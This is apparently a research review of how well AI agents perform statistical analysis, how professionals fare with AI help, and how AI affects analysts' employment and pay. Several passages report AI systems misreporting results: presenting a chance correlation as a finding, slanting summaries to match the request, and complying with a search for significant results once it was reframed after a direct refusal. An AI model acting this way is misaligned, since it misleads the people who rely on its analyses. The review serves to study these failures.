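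The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Those that counted dollars found growth of 6.1 per cent a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. This choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their answers. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so the disagreement was about which question to answer. A statistician would settle that at the start of the analysis by asking which kind of volume the client cared about.

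Agents running the same model also tended to choose the same methods. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 chose one statistic, while 87 per cent of those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose another. All 150 agents estimated change with a trend regression, whereas 58 per cent of teams in the human project used a relative change. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of their own instructions may have favoured a regression.

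These habits make agreement between AI analyses hard to interpret. If ten hospitals ask the same model whether reminders work and get similar answers, the evidence may be strong, or the model may have made the same debatable choice ten times. Ten statisticians who trained in different places are less likely to all overlook the same problem, although they may cost much more and a few of their answers may be absurd.

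Prediction is easier to judge because the tester can compare each forecast with what happened. A team from the University of California, San Francisco and Wayne State University gave eight chatbots datasets on pregnancy that more than a hundred human groups had worked on in earlier competitions. ScienceBlog's *With Right Prompts, AI Can Analyze Big Data Accurately* reports that four couldn't produce code that ran. The best AI-written models matched or beat the median human entry on all four tasks. One task was to estimate the age of a pregnancy from chemical marks on placental DNA. The best AI-written model had an average error of 1.12 weeks, compared with 1.24 for the leading human team.

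The human competitors had some extra information and could submit several models, while each chatbot had one attempt and no chance to fix its code. The leading chatbot was o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Half the chatbots failed to write working code, but this is probably the most outdated result in this group of studies, because agents now remove almost all such failures.

### Checking the result

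In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a randomly generated dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities each month, with a p-value of 0.019, and added a chart, although the pattern had arisen by chance.

He asked whether the analysis was robust, since Claude had "compared a lot of things". Claude acknowledged running about 25 tests, corrected for the number of tests, and withdrew the finding.

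The arithmetic shows why the number of tests matters. When there is no real effect, a single test at the 5 per cent level has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. If 25 such tests are independent, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95^25, or about 28 per cent. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 0.72, or 72 per cent.

About 38 per cent of such searches would produce at least one p-value of 0.019 or lower (1 − 0.981^25). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.019 × 25 = 0.475, far above the 0.05 threshold. Kucharski's tests used the same people and columns, so they weren't fully independent and these percentages are approximate.

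His question was more leading than it looks, because he named the problem in it. Someone who knew nothing about multiple testing would have had no reason to ask it and might have put the chart in a report.

When Kucharski made the same request in a new session, Claude reported that women took part in twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. The correction also wouldn't have been enough here, because multiplying by 25 gives 0.0025, which is still significant. Either this was a rare coincidence, the session had run far more tests, or the test didn't suit the data. Somebody would have to read the code to find out which.

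In the Moorfields test, the AI also depended on being asked to run checks. The main method, Cox regression, assumes that the effect of each factor stays proportionally the same over time. No run checked this assumption unprompted, although one mentioned it in its plan. When Wu and colleagues asked for diagnostic checks, 17 of 18 runs successfully tested whether the explanatory variables overlapped too much. The published human analysis was also flawed, since several of its variables violated the proportionality assumption.

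*Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that silent errors persist even when an AI agent repeatedly checks its own work. It proposes software that ties each of the agent's choices to specific evidence in the source files and raises an alarm if the evidence is missing. On three standard tests, this software reduced both silent errors and the number of tasks on which the agent delivered nothing.

Gao and Xiao tried a simple form of peer review, in which their 150 agents received written AI comments and revised their work, but the agents still disagreed about as much as before. The disagreement shrank sharply only when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied them.

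They had better results with a second system, which divided the work among agents. One agent listed the reasonable ways to analyse a published paper's data, another judged which were valid, a third ran them and a fourth reviewed the code. Across ten papers, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. The procedure would have produced believable numbers, but the reviewing agent caught the error before any person looked at the code.

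The same system also tested whether each paper's main conclusion held up under other reasonable choices of analysis. This check used to be expensive, but the system did it for a median cost of $56 a paper. In two of the ten papers, no valid alternative gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. Gao and Xiao caution against treating such results as verdicts, partly because an AI agent decided which alternatives counted as valid. Few hospital statisticians have time to run 150 versions of an analysis, so AI may end up doing more of this checking than people ever did.

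### Interpreting and writing up

Wu and colleagues compared AI-written results line by line with the output of each analysis and found very few discrepancies. They also rated 17 longer summaries on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published paper. Eight were fully satisfactory, seven had small problems, and two contained mistakes that could matter to patients. One described a drug as superior on an outcome for which the published analysis had found no difference. The other reported an effect in the wrong direction because of an error in the code, and described the result as a paradox. Good writing, whether by a person or AI, can make an unnoticed error more convincing.

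The wording of a request can distort a model's interpretation of results. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of four invented studies. The first showed a real effect. In the second, a confounding factor (something else that varied with the treatment) explained the apparent effect. The third gave convincing evidence of little effect, and the fourth was too small to be conclusive. They paired each summary with each of four requests and collected 30 responses to every combination, 480 in all.

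With a neutral request, the model misstated the finding in one of 120 responses. When told to be brutally critical, it cast unjustified doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30. When told to search for anything significant, it misreported the small study in all 30. It seldom claimed an effect, and usually called the result credible evidence that there was none, although the study was too small to rule one out. The model never misreported the confounded study under any request, perhaps because the summary contained an explicit warning sign. Another AI model judged the responses, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

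Balani and Panda also describe an experiment in which Asher and colleagues tested coding agents on four published datasets with little or no effect to find. The agents refused a direct request for significant results as misconduct, but complied when the researchers described the same search as a way of exploring uncertainty. A statistician who knows her manager might recognise the second request as another way of asking for significant results.

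### Which steps AI takes over first

The tests suggest the following order of steps, from easiest to hardest for employers to hand over to AI. The order is a judgment, because no study has tested all the steps on the same analyses.

| Step | Main weakness in the tests | Have newer models fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and fitting to a clear specification | Silent failures | Crashes mostly; silent failures only in part |
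| Drafting the report | Slant that follows the request | Unknown |
| Cleaning | Wrong limits on which records to include | Probably in part |
| Checking | Few diagnostics without a prompt | Probably in part, with separate reviewing agents |
| Choosing the method and interpreting the result | Unsuitable tests, misread relationships | Probably improved, since training helps |
| Agreeing the question and designing the study | Questions that follow the available columns | Few tests |
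| Defending the result | Untested | Unknown |

The order largely follows how easily someone can check the result. Separate experiments with professionals test how well people do these steps with AI's help.

Newer models still sometimes fail silently. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra treated blanks caused by its own output limit as a discovery. Such failures will probably become rarer, which creates an awkward incentive for employers.

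Suppose a hospital statistician earning $60 an hour takes four hours to check an analysis of ten scripts and always finds any error, so each check costs $240. If 3 per cent of scripts fail silently, about one analysis in four contains an error, and the hospital pays roughly $900 for each faulty analysis she finds. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.5 per cent, only about one analysis in twenty contains an error, and the price rises to about $4,900. At that price, the hospital may reasonably stop checking a monthly dashboard, but a company running a clinical trial would have good reason to keep paying, because one wrong value can cost it far more.

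## Experiments with professionals who work with AI

Whether a hospital can safely stop checking a dashboard depends partly on the people who use the AI, because they word the request, read the output and decide whether to believe it. Tests of AI alone leave these people out, but several research teams have given professionals the same task with different amounts of AI help. Most of the trials closest to analysts' work took place in 2024 with GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o. Their figures for speed and accuracy are therefore out of date, but their findings about who benefits and who notices mistakes may last longer.

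### What random assignment can show

Suppose a researcher gives 30 hospital statisticians the same appointment records and picks 15 at random to use AI. If the statisticians chose for themselves, the AI users might be the better programmers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the average score with AI minus the average score without it estimates the effect of having AI. In small groups, chance can still produce a difference. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 4 × √(2/15), or about 1.5 points, so the gap would have to be about 3 points to be distinguishable from chance.

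Such a trial lasts an hour or a day, and the participants then return to their usual jobs whatever the result. A researcher can therefore learn that AI halves the time an analysis takes and still not know how many statisticians a hospital will employ.

The measured gain also depends on which tasks the researcher picks. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expects the gain in the value of people's work to be at least the gain on the tasks they did before AI and at most the gain on the tasks they do afterwards. Suppose the statistician used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 in meetings, and AI makes her code five times as fast. Her old week's work now takes 24 hours, a gain of 1.67 times. If she spends the 16 hours she saves on more coding, she does coding each week that would once have taken 100 hours, so the gain on her new tasks is 120/40, or 3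 times. But much of that coding wouldn't have been worth her time before AI, so the hospital isn't getting three times the value.

Researchers are also struggling to find people who will work without AI. In METR's first study, experienced open-source developers took 20 per cent longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. METR started a second study in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers declined to join because they didn't want to give up AI. Those who declined probably gain more from AI than those who took part, so the results would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Some developers told METR that they now chose tasks that suit agents. Becker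 and colleagues concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on developers' speed, and began redesigning the study.

### Outsiders doing an analyst's work

The first well-known studies, in 2023, suggested that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, and ChatGPT cut the time they took by about 40 per cent. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did better with GPT-4 on tasks within the model's ability and worse on a task outside it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer service agents while their firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, which made the study close to an experiment. In all three studies, the weaker or less experienced workers gained most. The slowdown among METR's experienced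 developers fits that pattern. A later BCG trial, which Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, fits it only in part. Consultants who could already code gained less than average from AI on a statistics task (16 points, against an average of 20) but more than average on a harder prediction task (27 points, against an average of 17).

That trial, from March and April 2024, is the best evidence on whether someone without an analyst's training can do an analyst's work. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned 986 consultants to one of two groups. One group got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and a short training in how to use it for technical problems. The other got training in Google and in sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Each consultant then received two of three 90-minute tasks:

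- writing Python code to clean and join two files and answer a question about the customers in them
- answering questions about statistics, including what was wrong with a plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage
- building a model of football results and judging how predictable each match was.

The designers made sure that ChatGPT would get every task wrong if a consultant simply handed the task over. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far each group of consultants fell short of the data scientists, in percentage points.

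| Task | Without AI | With AI | With AI, already able to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

The remaining gap in coding between the consultants with AI and the data scientists could have been due to chance. The gap was larger in prediction, where the consultants had to choose their own method. The coding task came with guidelines on handling missing, junk and duplicate entries, so someone who knew the data had already made many of the decisions a hospital statistician makes when cleaning records.

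In its account of the trial, BCG answers "an unequivocal yes" to whether AI can expand what employees are able to do. Wiles and colleagues are more careful, writing that the consultants' work was not interchangeable with the data scientists'. The trial also compared outsiders using AI with specialists working without it, a situation now unlikely in an office. Data scientists with the same tool might have stayed well ahead or done equally good work in half the time, but the trial had no group that could test either possibility.

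There is fairly strong evidence that AI lets outsiders do part of a specialist's work on short, well-specified tasks. Only 487 consultants finished both tasks, but the two groups dropped out at similar rates, and the effect on coding is too large to explain by more motivated consultants staying. Models have also become much better at coding since the experiment. There is little experimental evidence that an outsider can take a whole project from a manager's vague question to a result worth acting on, because the experiment didn't require any consultant to do this. Even so, the result for short tasks matters for the standing and pay of analysts whose coding sets them apart from their colleagues.

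### Noticing a wrong result

After the tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems, four of which it could not solve. The consultants who had just spent hours with ChatGPT rated its chances on those four between 5 and 10 points higher than the others did, so using the tool had made them worse at judging it. However, the problems included noughts and crosses and drawing a word in typed symbols, so misjudging them is only indirect evidence that someone would accept a bad regression.

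In the statistics task of the same trial, however, consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it at finding faults in an analysis plan of the kind AI might produce. But the consultants knew there were questions to answer about the plan, while a manager who receives a finished report containing a silent failure has no such prompt.

Training in statistics doesn't guarantee that people notice mistakes either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis* (2025) reports a trial at the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute with 31 students and staff who had taken its main statistics courses or had equivalent experience. They had 45 minutes to analyse a simulated health dataset. About half worked entirely inside ChatGPT, which ran the analysis. The rest used the statistical programs R or Stata and could ask ChatGPT for help. The researchers had planned a third group without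 AI but recruited too few people, so the trial can't show whether AI helped.

The people who worked inside ChatGPT finished in 38 minutes on average, compared with 45 for those who used R or Stata, and made clearer charts. They averaged 9.4 points out of 17, compared with 8.5 for the R and Stata group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only one of the 15 ChatGPT users avoided every mistake serious enough to make the results wrong, compared with four of the 15 R or Stata users who submitted their work. The R and Stata group more often chose the right model and dealt properly with confounding variables.

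A split as uneven as one against four would occur by chance about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence that R and Stata are safer. The overall error rate is more worrying, since 25 of the 30 analyses contained a serious mistake. The time limit probably explains some of these mistakes. The group with more wrong answers also produced better charts, so a supervisor who judged the work by its charts would have preferred that group.

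*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested error-finding directly, in a much larger trial than the Swiss one. It assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team received a published study in economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce the published numbers by rerunning the code, look for errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable choices of method.

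Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the published numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
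| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-led column is mostly of historical interest. The events ran from February to November 2024, and participants later described made-up reasoning, limits on how much text ChatGPT could take in at once, and long rounds of debugging. Agents that can open the files and run the code themselves have since removed much of the difficulty. Brodeur and colleagues already regarded 37 per cent as a lower bound.

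The comparison between the first two columns is stronger evidence. The AI-assisted teams had ChatGPT in addition to everything the human-only teams had, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), and Brodeur and colleagues had named error counts as a main outcome before all but the pilot event. The cause is unclear. People who could ask ChatGPT for a summary of the code may have read less of it themselves. ChatGPT may also have drawn their attention to minor errors, of which they found slightly more, although that difference could be due to chance.

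In focus groups the next year, members of AI-assisted teams said that AI had sped up their work, but their recorded times to reproduce the numbers did not differ significantly from those of the human-only teams. Within the AI-assisted group, teams with more experience of AI seemed to find errors sooner, but there were too few such teams to be sure. A team with a 2026 model might well do better than either group did in 2024, because AI agents have since caught serious errors when reviewing other agents' analyses.

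The evidence that AI helps outsiders do the work is stronger than the evidence that it leaves them unable to recognise a wrong result. The best evidence on missed errors comes from trained researchers, while the evidence from outsiders concerns puzzles and guided questions. A direct test would give managers and statisticians the same AI-written analyses, some with silent failures, and count how many failures each group caught. Brodeur and colleagues' participants included many economists, some from central banks. Comparable trials with financial analysts and accountants are harder to find, so applying these results to them assumes that checking a valuation or a set of accounts is much like checking a regression.

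### A newer model against an older one

Comparing two AI models avoids having to find people who will work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

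METR presents the result as an unpolished research note, and it covers a single task. The result doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it, since both groups had AI. If the figure is even roughly right, speed measurements from 2024 are of little use for planning a department in 2027.

The task also had an unusually clear measure of success, because anyone can time a script before and after a change. A statistician deciding which patients a reminder study should cover has no such measure. Few trials have looked beyond technical staff and consultants. The UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot on common work tasks aimed at a representative sample of the UK workforce.

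### Learning while using AI

People who can't check AI's work might learn to through practice, unless AI changes what they practise. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All wrote Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

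The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. AI saved about two minutes, a difference that could be chance. The saving was small partly because several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The study came from Anthropic, which says the engineers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned by fixing them. The result should concern a hospital that wants its junior statistician to supervise AI agents, since finding faults is the skill she would need most.

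Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
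| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the engineers without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33 per cent. On these figures, the whole drop in scores came from people who let the assistant do the coding or debugging.

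However, the engineers chose how to work, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The 86 per cent figure comes from two people. Seven of the 12 high scorers wrote their own code, which suggests that AI does little harm to learning when people use it like a textbook. But using it that way also saves an employer the least work.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions readers' quick conclusion that the paper proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The engineers with AI weren't slower. The quiz covered one library, Trio, and came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember after six months or whether someone who used Trio with AI every day would catch up.

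BCG's trial had a different result on learning, although it is sometimes grouped with this one. Afterwards, the consultants answered five technical questions without AI, including one on the chance of getting three heads in a row. Those who had used ChatGPT did no better or worse than those who had spent the same hours with Google and Stack Overflow, so doing a data scientist's task had not taught them data science. A few hours may be too little for either method.

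Trials in education suggest that the design of an AI tool affects how well people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand school pupils, in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. Pupils who used AI with guidance and input from teachers did about as well on the exam as pupils who never had AI. In another trial, with 968 participants, people practised empathic conversation while AI assessed and coached them, and most of their measured skills improved by about one standard deviation.

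A hospital could copy that arrangement by having a trainee write the analysis and an agent criticise it, though the trainee would then take about as long as before AI. It is uncertain whether this would work. The researchers in these trials randomly assigned the tool but did not fully observe how people thought while using it, so they can't be sure that the learners who did well were the ones who did the thinking themselves.

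## Employment and pay by occupation

Payroll records, tax registers and government surveys cover jobs and pay over several years, but they don't record why an employer stopped hiring. Researchers therefore compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most have found no general loss of jobs in exposed occupations. Several have found weaker employment among workers in their early twenties, but they disagree about how much of this weakness comes from AI.

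### How the comparison works

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The figures in this example are invented.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2019 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysts (high exposure) | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Physiotherapists (low exposure) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

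After November 2022, the number of young analysts fell by 10 per cent, from 1,000 to 900, while the number of young physiotherapists grew by 5 per cent. Without AI, the number of analysts might have grown too. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −10 − 5 = −15 percentage points. If the number of analysts had also grown by 5 per cent, there would be 1,050 of them. The actual number is 14 per cent lower.

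Both calculations assume that the two occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI. They may not have, because the number of analysts rose by 11 per cent in the three years before ChatGPT while the number of physiotherapists didn't change (see the 2019 column). Some of the later fall may just be the end of a boom. If the comparison starts in 2019, the estimate shrinks to −5 points.

The method also measures only the gap between groups. If 50 graduates who would have become analysts train as physiotherapists instead, the gap widens because one group shrinks and the other grows, even though nobody is out of work.

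### Young workers on American payrolls

The most widely discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using the 2023 task ratings.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (1 − 0.89/1.10).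 The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed.

The losses were greatest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this using records of how people use Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 per cent lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. Using AI to assist workers had no clear effect in that age group, and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

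Young people's employment also grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. The study's index of codified knowledge includes mathematics and analysing data, so a newly qualified statistician has a lot of this knowledge. But after the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the remaining difference in employment growth could be due to chance.

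Base pay changed little, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Employers may be slow to adjust salaries, or AI may be removing some tasks that need expertise and some that don't, with opposite effects on pay. The records also exclude bonuses, which can be a large part of a financial analyst's income.

The gap may be smaller nationally than at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment growth in the most exposed group was 13 points lower than in the least exposed group in ADP's records, but only 2 points lower in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, young workers in exposed jobs did much better than those in other jobs, according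 to the census survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of this. Even so, the evidence of a weaker job market is clearer for young analysts applying to banks than for those applying to hospitals.

### Danish and Canadian records

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has better data on who uses AI. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, financial advisers, marketing professionals and software developers.

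Two years after ChatGPT's release, people who used chatbots had fared about the same as similar people who did not. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent, positive or negative, on earnings or hours. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said AI had made them much more productive.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But employment of young workers did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against AI as the cause, but it is not conclusive, because AI could also reduce employment at firms counted as non-adopters. A firm that expects to adopt AI next year may stop hiring juniors now, and a firm that loses clients to a rival with AI may have to cut jobs. The records also end in December 2024, before agents could do much of an analyst's work.

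Humlum and Vestergaard did find that, in workplaces that promoted AI, about 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few people switched to raise average earnings. Chatbots may not have caused the switching, because ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to look for a better job.

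*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of jobs' exposure to AI. In jobs that AI might replace more easily than assist, such as those of economists, accountants, software engineers and data entry clerks, employment rose by about 10 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women. This was not significantly different from growth in other jobs.

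Employment rose by about 5 per cent among people aged 15 to 29 and by 10 per cent among those aged 30 to 49, but exposure to AI made no significant difference within either age group. Employment grew little or not at all among people without a degree or a trade qualification. Jobs that involve a lot of coding grew as fast as others overall, but the number of coders under 30 stagnated. This resembles the American pattern, though Mehdi and Frenette warn that some of the trends began before ChatGPT and that immigration and trade disputes with the United States also affected the labour market.

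### Unemployment, wages and layoffs

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly checks American data for effects of AI. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's analysis of 14 October found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains that mass automation would reduce the share of people in the jobs most at risk, so the mix is a sensible place to look for large effects. But a loss of a few thousand jobs among statisticians could easily be too small to show up there.

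Two studies found little evidence that AI has harmed new graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares Americans aged 22 to 27 with and without a college degree. The graduates work in occupations much more exposed to AI, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the two groups could have lost work for different reasons.

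Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work and AI use was more widespread. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official unemployment rate excludes people who haven't recently searched for a job, so they also counted graduates who hadn't searched but said they wanted one. Including this group raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

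Comparing graduates with non-graduates can hide differences among graduates, since some enter less exposed occupations such as nursing. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, compared occupations and found that unemployment had risen more in exposed ones since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but weren't losing jobs any faster. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, also found that job finding had fallen most among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations. But workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the national decline in job finding since mid-2023, so AI can't explain all of it.

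*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) draws on records of Claude use to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm with a financial interest in how AI affects companies' costs.

The 6.7 per cent figure probably means that wages were that much lower than they would otherwise have been. Edlich and Slok estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary. The fall was 24.3 per cent for service workers, who use AI relatively little, so the method may be picking up something other than the effect of AI. The highest earners showed no significant effect, and most statisticians and data scientists earn well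 above the national average, so the study offers little evidence that AI has reduced their pay.

*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs strategist Sarah Dong sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. An October memo from the bank added finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Market research analysts and financial analysts often work in these industries, but the findings don't report on these occupations separately. Dong also counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026. That total is small in an economy with about 170 million jobs, and it may be unreliable, since a company that overhired may prefer to blame AI.

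### Official figures for analytical jobs

Most of these methods can't detect what is happening to statisticians because there are too few of them. Statisticians hold about 32,200 of 170 million jobs, so a survey of 60,000 workers would include about 11 statisticians, and perhaps none aged 22 to 25. Researchers have to infer their prospects from larger groups.

Official figures show little sign of a collapse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median pay of mathematicians and statisticians at $104,350 in 2024 and projects 8 per cent more jobs by 2034, an increase of about 2,700. It puts the 2024 median for data scientists at $112,590. Data science jobs are projected to grow by 35 per cent by 2035, ten times the 3.5 per cent projection for all American jobs reported in Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026).

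WageDex, a site that republishes official pay data, puts data scientists' median pay at $120,230 in May 2025, nearly 7 per cent higher than in 2024. Data scientists may be getting raises, but a median can also rise because firms stop hiring juniors. In a department with salaries of $70,000, $80,000, $110,000, $120,000 and $150,000, the median is $110,000. If the two lowest-paid people leave and nobody replaces them, the median rises to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise.

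The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *It adds up* (2026) projects a weaker outlook for economists, with employment growth of only 1 per cent. People who have run government economics offices disagree about how AI will affect the number of posts. EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, thinks ten people with AI could now handle much of its analytical work. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists. Both could be right if demand for analysis grows enough as its price falls.

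Government budgets also affect employment, because federal agencies employ many statisticians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that federal employment will fall by 3.4 per cent by 2035, while employment in professional, scientific and technical services will grow by 8.6 per cent. If an agency cancels a survey to save money, its statisticians may lose their jobs, and a comparison of occupations would include those losses in the figures for an exposed occupation even though AI did not cause them.

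### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different age groups. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among those workers therefore amounts to only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. A study of all ages could easily miss it, and so could the Canadian comparison, whose youngest group ran from 15 to 29 and included teenagers working in shops.

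The starting date matters as much in real data as in the invented table. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* puts the start of recent graduates' difficulties even earlier. In the summer of 2021, their employment rate was 12.1 percentage points above the rate for all workers. This lead had shrunk by 0.6 points when ChatGPT was released, and by another point a year later, a period when few employers could have used AI to replace juniors.

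Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed group had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed group, compared with 2018–2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022. If the decline were only a correction, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

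Higher interest rates are another possible cause. American rates began to rise in March 2022, and many technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how much employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
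|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

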